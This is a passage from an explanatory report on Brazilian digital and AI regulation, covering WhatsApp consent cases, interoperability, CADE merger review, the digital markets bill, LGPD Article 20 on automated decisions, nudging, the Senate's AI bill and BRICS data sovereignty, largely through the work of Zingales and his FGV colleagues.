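Zingales found competition reasoning in this consumer case. AGCM held that people relied on WhatsApp too heavily to give it up easily, and that the company had used this reliance to obtain broader consent than the service required. He compared this with leveraging, in which a company uses its power in one market to gain an advantage in another. He also suggested that an authority could treat it as exploitation. If data is the price of the service, a dominant company that demands too much of it may be imposing unfair terms, much as it would by charging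 an excessive price. He thought AGCM should have measured WhatsApp's market power more rigorously, for example by estimating how readily users would switch.

Data protection law raised the separate question of whether the consent was valid. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had already ordered Facebook to stop processing German WhatsApp users' data for lack of effective consent. A week after the Italian decisions, the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it inaccurate information, when it reviewed the merger, about whether Facebook could match users' accounts across the two services.

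Zingales concluded that the three kinds of authority should work closely together, and supported a proposal for a "digital clearing house" where they could discuss which law best suited a case. The Court of Justice took a similar view in 2023, when it held that a competition authority may take a breach of data protection law into account but must cooperate with the data protection authorities.

Brazilian authorities tried joint action in 2021, when WhatsApp told users in Brazil to accept new terms or risk losing the app. *Inter-agency coordination and digital platform regulation* (2024), a study of the case based on documents and nine interviews, describes how a consumer group's letter brought together CADE, the data protection authority, the national consumer secretariat and federal prosecutors. In May 2021 the four jointly asked the companies not to process or share data under the new terms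 until they had examined the matter. A year later they published closing minutes that recorded their disagreements.

The Italian authority acted alone and could impose a fine within its own mandate. The Brazilian bodies covered more of the problem, but each still interpreted its own mandate. The study found that limited capacity and autonomy held the cooperation back, and that personal relationships did much to make it work. Such cooperation may therefore not survive a change of staff.

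CADE is examining WhatsApp again in 2026, this time over rivals' access to users. According to MLex's *WhatsApp's reach shapes Brazil-specific antitrust test for AI competition*, it is considering whether the app's near-universal use in Brazil makes its owner, now called Meta, a gatekeeper for AI services. AI companies can also reach people through their own apps and websites, so the answer will depend largely on how well those substitute for WhatsApp.

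### Interoperability and data portability

Zingales has written several times about interoperability, which lets separate services exchange data and work together. It can give users alternatives to a platform, which a fine for past conduct does not. FGV Direito Rio lists *An Interoperating Social Media Environment*, a brief he wrote with Parminder Singh, Paulo José Lara, Camila Leite, Seán Ó Siochrú and Maria Luisa Stasi for the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20. He and Belli also wrote a 2023 chapter on interoperability as a way to foster open digital ecosystems in the BRICS countries.

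The argument for interoperability rests on network effects. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, so a better rival cannot attract them one at a time. Data portability lets a user take her photos and contacts to the rival, but her friends stay behind. With interoperability, she could leave and still exchange messages with them, so the old network would have to compete on quality to keep its users.

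Banking offers a working model in open banking, which lets a customer tell her bank to share her account history with another lender. That lender can then judge her creditworthiness and offer a cheaper loan. In the title of a 2023 chapter, Zingales describes open banking and instant payments as a new wave of "pro-competitive regulation" in finance.

Social networks are harder to open to rivals than banks. A bank statement mostly concerns one customer, while a conversation contains other people's words, and those people may not want a second company to have them. Each connection also gives attackers another way in, and two encrypted messaging services must agree on how to protect messages that pass between them. A company may invest less in features it must share with its rivals. These problems are a reason to begin with narrow functions, such as messaging between users who have both agreed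 to it.

European competition law has generally made it hard to order companies to interoperate. Zingales notes that Microsoft's liability for withholding interoperability information depended on that information being indispensable to its rivals. In Brazil, CADE has used settlements to open platforms somewhat. Brazil's submission in OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) describes Apple's commitments to allow other app stores and payment processors on its phones and to let developers tell users about other ways to pay. In it, Brazil also warns that better disclosure may achieve little if people still have no practical alternative.

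### Mergers between companies that do not compete

An authority can also act before a platform grows by acquisition. In a 2022 article in *World Competition*, Zingales and Renzetti reviewed Brazil's experience with conglomerate mergers in digital ecosystems. Companies in a conglomerate merger neither compete with nor supply each other. A shopping platform that buys a payments company removes no rival, so an authority that checks only for lost competition between the two may find nothing wrong. But the buyer could combine the two companies' data or favour its own payment service at the checkout.

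CADE has rarely intervened in digital mergers. Parisi (2024), in *Comments to the Brazilian Ministry of Economy’s consultations on Digital Platforms Regulation*, reports that CADE reviewed 233 between 1995 and April 2023, approved 224 without restrictions and imposed restrictions in three. Either few of these mergers were harmful or CADE missed some that were. Parisi thinks companies notify too many harmless deals because inflation has roughly halved the real value of the 2012 turnover thresholds. CADE can also call in a merger below the thresholds for review within a year of its completion.

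### The digital markets bill

The bill now before the Senate would let CADE act without first proving an abuse. CADE would impose special duties on companies it designates as "economic agents of systemic relevance". Almost all the big technology companies could meet the bill's criteria for designation, according to Andrade (2026) in *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*.

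A council that includes academics and non-governmental organisations would advise the new superintendence that prepares the cases, and CADE's tribunal would still make the final decisions. Merger review would stay with the existing general superintendence. The amendments that deputies rejected, listed by the Câmara dos Deputados, show how much discretion this leaves CADE:

| Rejected amendment | What the Chamber's text therefore allows |
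|---|---|
| Designation only after a final CADE conviction | CADE can designate a company that it has never convicted |
| Designation of the investigated company alone | Designation can cover the whole corporate group |
| Final word on designation for Congress | CADE keeps the final word |
| A closed list of duties | CADE can impose duties that the bill does not list |
| No charge for interoperability | A company can charge for the interoperability that CADE orders |

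The government argues that large platforms operate in many connected businesses, such as online shopping, payments and advertising, and can use one to hold back competitors in another. It cites recent reforms in Germany, Japan and Britain. The Google Shopping case also supports acting earlier, since a rival may not survive seven years of proceedings.

Parisi, who also opposed an earlier bill, PL 2768/2022, argues that CADE already has the powers it needs and that new rules could discourage innovation and investment in Brazil. He cites a study by CADE's own economists, who found that foreign reports in favour of regulation gave too little attention to the platforms' investments and to the risk that companies would influence a specialised regulator. He wrote before the government introduced the present bill, which addresses part of his objection by keeping decisions with CADE and designating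 companies individually. His concern about investment still applies, especially with an open list of duties.

Before his JOTA article on the bill, Zingales had made arguments that support both sides of the debate over it. In 2019 he argued for some checks on algorithms before any harm occurred, which fits the bill's approach. He also warned that vague duties deter useful innovation, which would apply to an open list of duties unless CADE defined each one precisely.

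The left-wing party PSOL proposed the rejected amendment on charging. A fee would help a platform recover the cost of building and securing the connection, which partly answers the objection about investment. But a high enough fee would keep rivals out as effectively as a refusal. The European Commission anticipated this in Google Shopping, where it barred Google from charging rivals a fee that would have the same effect as the original infringement. If the Senate keeps the Chamber's text, CADE will probably have to decide what price for interoperability is reasonable.

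## Automated decisions, AI regulation and data governance

Brazil has no general AI law yet, so people who object to an automated decision rely mainly on the LGPD. Article 20 gives them the right to a review, but the law does not require a human to carry it out.

### Article 20 and the missing human reviewer

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are made solely by automated processing of their personal data. These include decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, according to LGPD Brazil's English version of the article, *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*. People can also ask the organisation for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. If the organisation withholds this information to protect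 trade secrets, the data protection authority, the ANPD, may audit the system for discrimination.

The word "solely" narrows the right. If an employee approves whatever the system recommends, the organisation can argue that a human made the decision and that Article 20 does not apply.

The 2018 law guaranteed a review by a natural person. President Michel Temer removed those words by provisional measure that December. Congress restored human review in 2019 in a milder form that let the ANPD adjust the requirement to an organisation's size and the volume of data it handled. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed this in July 2019, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand. An organisation can therefore answer a request for review by running another program or, arguably, by rerunning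 the same one.

The cost argument has some force for a company that makes thousands of small decisions a day. But the vetoed text already allowed lighter duties for small companies, which answered much of that objection.

Zingales and Bakonyi (2022), in *Aceitabilidade do nudging* ("The acceptability of nudging"), regard the protection in Article 20 as precarious. They compare it with the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which generally forbids solely automated decisions with significant effects. The GDPR makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Brazilian law instead allows solely automated decisions and offers a review afterwards.

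Zingales and Bakonyi consider a right to contest more valuable than a right to request a review, because the person can obtain an explanation and argue against it. They also write that Brazil has no right to object to data processing. This is slightly overstated, since the LGPD lets people object to processing done without their consent if it breaks the law.

They do not discuss the veto. In the body of the article they note that Brazil did not adopt the right to human intervention, which matches the law in force, but their conclusion describes human review as the main control available there.

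The ANPD may clarify what a proper review involves. In May 2025, it published a summary of the responses to a public call on AI and automated decisions as part of its regulatory agenda for 2025–26, according to Furtado's *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*.

### Nudging and defective consent

Zingales and Bakonyi mainly discuss influence over decisions that people make themselves. They are most worried about "hypernudging", the legal scholar Karen Yeung's term for nudges that an algorithm personalises in real time using large amounts of data. In their example, an online pharmaceutical company profiles a man using his medical data while he is falling into debt. It then texts him attractive offers that match his health needs and spending habits.

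To judge how intrusive a nudge is, they borrow three degrees from the regulation scholar Robert Baldwin:

- A first-degree nudge gives people information and leaves them to think about it.
- A second-degree nudge uses a known weakness, such as inertia, but people can readily see how it works. An organ donation scheme that enrols everyone who does not opt out is an example.
- A third-degree nudge works in a way that its target can hardly perceive.

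A more intrusive nudge must come with a clearer warning and an easier way out. Zingales and Bakonyi expect the pharmacy texts to sway even people who would rather resist them. They applied Baldwin's categories and did not measure any effect, so this is only a plausible prediction.

In their view, consumer law offers limited help. It applies after the harm has occurred and covers only consumer relationships, and the target of a nudge can rarely prove its effect because companies do not publish their studies. Data protection law applies earlier, since organisations must record what they do with data and why. If they rely on consent, they must be able to prove that the person gave it freely and understood what it covered.

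The LGPD also forbids processing on the basis of defective consent, which in Brazilian civil law includes consent resulting from error, deceit or coercion. Zingales and Bakonyi discuss this only briefly, writing that whoever corrupts another person's consent should be liable and that coercion could even justify criminal liability. But a nudge is hard to treat as coercion, because coercion requires the threat of a serious and unjust harm and a nudge by definition leaves other options open. Deceit is the more promising argument, though it fits a misleading screen much better than an accurate offer made when someone is vulnerable.

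Zingales and Bakonyi develop a different remedy in more detail. The LGPD lets organisations process some data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. Under their proposal, a company could rely on this ground for a nudge only if the nudge is transparent, benefits the person whose data it uses, and lets her object. The more intrusive the nudge, the easier it would have to be to object. The pharmacy could not rely on legitimate interest, because that ground does not cover sensitive data such as health data. They consider consent the only possible basis there.

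This test requires a nudge to benefit the individual, whereas in competition law Zingales asks whether it benefits consumers across the market. A default setting that saves most customers money but leads a few into debt could pass the competition test and fail the individual one for those few. The individual test protects vulnerable people better, but it is harder to apply. The company would make the first assessment of its own nudge, and someone would have to decide whether an advert for new shoes "benefits" the person who sees it. A company that expects its nudge to fail could instead use the same persuasive design to get consent.

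Zingales and Bakonyi acknowledge that effects are difficult to measure in advance. They look to three American bills for a solution and prefer the Social Media NUDGE Act of 2022, which would have had scientific academies study possible interventions before the regulator acted. They reject the broader approach of the 2019 DETOUR Act, which would have required large platforms to get an independent board's approval for behavioural studies. Because websites test different designs almost every day, Zingales and Bakonyi would require prior approval only for studies likely to affect people significantly.

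### The AI bill that the Senate passed

In his June 2022 submission to the Senate's commission of jurists, Zingales asked for a principle of "self-monitoring" for algorithms, aimed especially at dominant companies, and recommended the nudging test. He suggested approval by expert review boards and continued monitoring for nudges too complex for ordinary users to assess. The commission's draft became bill PL 2338/2023. Zingales has made no traceable public statement on the bill's text.

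The version of the bill that the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and bans those it classifies as posing excessive risk. These include systems designed to induce people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The ban overlaps with Zingales's concern about manipulation but sets a higher threshold than he does. A hidden nudge that only makes people overpay would probably remain legal under the bill, although consumer law might still prohibit it.

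High-risk systems are lawful but subject to extra duties, such as an assessment of their impact on people's rights. They include systems that screen job applicants, decide who gets into a school or university, or help to diagnose illness. People affected by them would have the right to receive an explanation, contest the result and obtain human review. The bill would supply most of what Zingales and Bakonyi found missing in Article 20, but it makes the right to human review depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

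The ANPD would coordinate supervision, while sector regulators such as the central bank would keep responsibility for their own fields. Fines could reach R$50 million per violation or, for a private company, 2% of its group's turnover in Brazil.

An earlier draft also classed large-scale automated systems that select and recommend social media content as high-risk. Senators removed this item in committee shortly before the final vote, after opposition members objected that it could lead to censorship. The Senate's text leaves the circulation of online content to separate legislation. The exclusion is defensible, because a regulator that supervises recommendation systems gains some influence over what people read. But under the Senate's text, a system that ranks posts for millions of people has fewer duties than one that sorts CVs for a single employer. The exclusion also departs from the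 risk-based approach to liability that Zingales and his FGV colleagues proposed in 2023, which treats recommendation systems as a major source of risk.

### A refused loan

Suppose a self-employed hairdresser applies for a R$10,000 loan in her bank's app, and a scoring system refuses her within seconds.

Nobody at the bank looked at her application, so Article 20 applies. She asks for a review and for the criteria. The bank replies that the system considers income, payment history and existing debts, but it keeps the weight of each factor secret. She can complain to the ANPD, which may audit the system but does not have to.

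How much the review helps her depends on what went wrong. If the system counted a debt she has already paid, she can have the record corrected, and even a fully automated review should then give a fairer result. If her data is accurate but the system marks down everyone with an irregular income, a second run will produce the same refusal, but a loan officer could look at two years of bank statements and see that she earns enough. The 2019 veto matters most in this second case. Even a human reviewer might not help if he is busy and trusts the score.

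Under the AI bill, the first question would be whether the scoring system is high-risk. The bill's original text named credit scoring. The Senate's list is more general and covers systems that control access to essential public and private services, so the bank could argue that an ordinary personal loan is not essential.

If the bank lost that argument, it would have to explain the refusal to her, let her contest it and provide human review. It would also have had to assess the system's effects on people's rights, which might have revealed the problem with irregular incomes before she applied. If the bank won, she would still have Article 20 and the bill's general protection against discrimination, but little else. Neither law would entitle her to the loan in either case.

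### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

Before the delay in June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had wanted a special committee to approve the text by 9 June and the full Chamber to vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). But the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Waiting for an agreement with the Senate makes sense procedurally, because the bill would return there if the Chamber changed it.

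The vote was postponed until after the October elections, and companies had to comply with the electoral court's AI rules for the campaign, which Startupi described as immediate and severe. At the start of October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). By early December there was still no sign of a vote, although the Chamber had taken up the digital markets bill.

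Human review might also return through a narrower law. In June, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). The bill provides for human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for algorithmic discrimination. As a consumer law, it would cover the hairdresser's loan but probably not a decision by an employer or a welfare office.

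### Facial recognition, inequality and generative AI

The gaps are wider when the police use AI. In a 2024 chapter on facial recognition, Belli, Gaspar and Zingales wrote that almost forty Brazilian cities had begun to use the technology in public safety, transport and border control, often as part of "smart city" programmes. They found no law specific to facial recognition and only minimal, incomplete guidance in general laws such as the LGPD and the Marco Civil. The LGPD is a particularly weak basis because it excludes data processing done solely for public security, which it leaves to a separate law.

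Supporters of these systems can answer that cameras find fugitives whom officers would miss, and that the constitution already limits what the police may do. It does, but its limits are too general to determine how long a city should keep images or how certain a match must be before an officer stops someone.

The AI bill would prohibit live biometric identification in public places, with broad exceptions. The police could use it to search for missing people, catch offenders in the act, recapture fugitives and, with a judge's permission, investigate crimes. A camera has to scan every passer-by to find one fugitive, so the exception for fugitives could in practice allow permanent scanning in a city that always has outstanding arrest warrants.

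Zingales and Belli also published an article in 2022 on AI, data protection and inequality in Latin America. Credit scoring shows why the link between these subjects is disputed. People who work informally leave fewer records, so an automated lender may wrongly treat them as bad risks. But a system that reads rent or phone payments may approve people a traditional bank would turn away. Each system has to be tested to find out which effect is larger, and this is difficult while lenders can keep their criteria secret.

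Zingales and H. Almeida Bazan wrote a 2025 chapter on market concentration and open source in generative AI. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, other companies can run and adapt the model without buying access. A Brazilian start-up could then build a legal or medical assistant on it and keep its customers' data on its own servers. Publishing weights does less to reduce concentration elsewhere in the industry. The developer can keep its next model closed, and the start-up still has to rent computing power and reach customers, often through the same large companies. This dependence is one reason CADE's inquiry into AI services on WhatsApp matters even when good open models are available.

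### CyberBRICS and data sovereignty

Dependence on foreign companies is also a theme of CyberBRICS, Belli's project at FGV. In *Data Protection in the BRICS Countries*, Belli and Doneda (2022) describe the project as the first attempt to analyse the digital policies of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. They found that the five countries' data protection laws were growing more alike, and argue for "legal interoperability", where different national laws can work together without being identical. Zingales contributes to this work mostly on competition, through the BRICS+ forum and his writing on interoperability.

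He and Belli combined the two themes in *International Data Privacy Law* in 2025, arguing for data governance that is sovereign yet integrated. Each country would keep control over its own rules but make them compatible enough for data to cross borders.

In separate work, *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, Belli (2025) defines AI sovereignty as a state's prerogative and capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. The capacity is harder to achieve than the prerogative. Brazil can pass a law that covers a foreign company's model, but the ANPD cannot enforce it well without staff who can examine the model.

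In *Building bridges to foster sustainable data flows amongst the BRICS countries*, Gaspar and Belli (2025) compare the countries' rules on sending data abroad and propose that they cooperate through existing BRICS meetings. Suppose a hospital in Recife wants an Indian laboratory to analyse patients' scans. The LGPD allows the transfer if India protects data adequately or if the contract contains safeguards such as clauses approved by the ANPD. If India recognised the same clauses, the two institutions could use one contract for transfers in both directions. If each country instead required data to stay on its own territory, the hospital might be unable to use the laboratory.

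Common clauses would therefore reduce the risk that sovereignty breaks up data flows, but they do much less to stop a government from using sovereignty to control its own people. Cambridge Blog's *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries* (2024) cites Russia as a warning. Russia introduced a data localisation rule in 2015 and a "sovereign internet" law in 2019, and the post links this policy to isolation and the risk of authoritarian control. Data stored inside a country is easier for its police and intelligence services to reach, even with an agreement between governments.

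Russia is a member of BRICS, so a common framework would have to work with its government or exclude Russia. People in each country would need courts and a data protection authority that can refuse the government's requests. Brazil has both, but its data protection law exempts much of what the police do.
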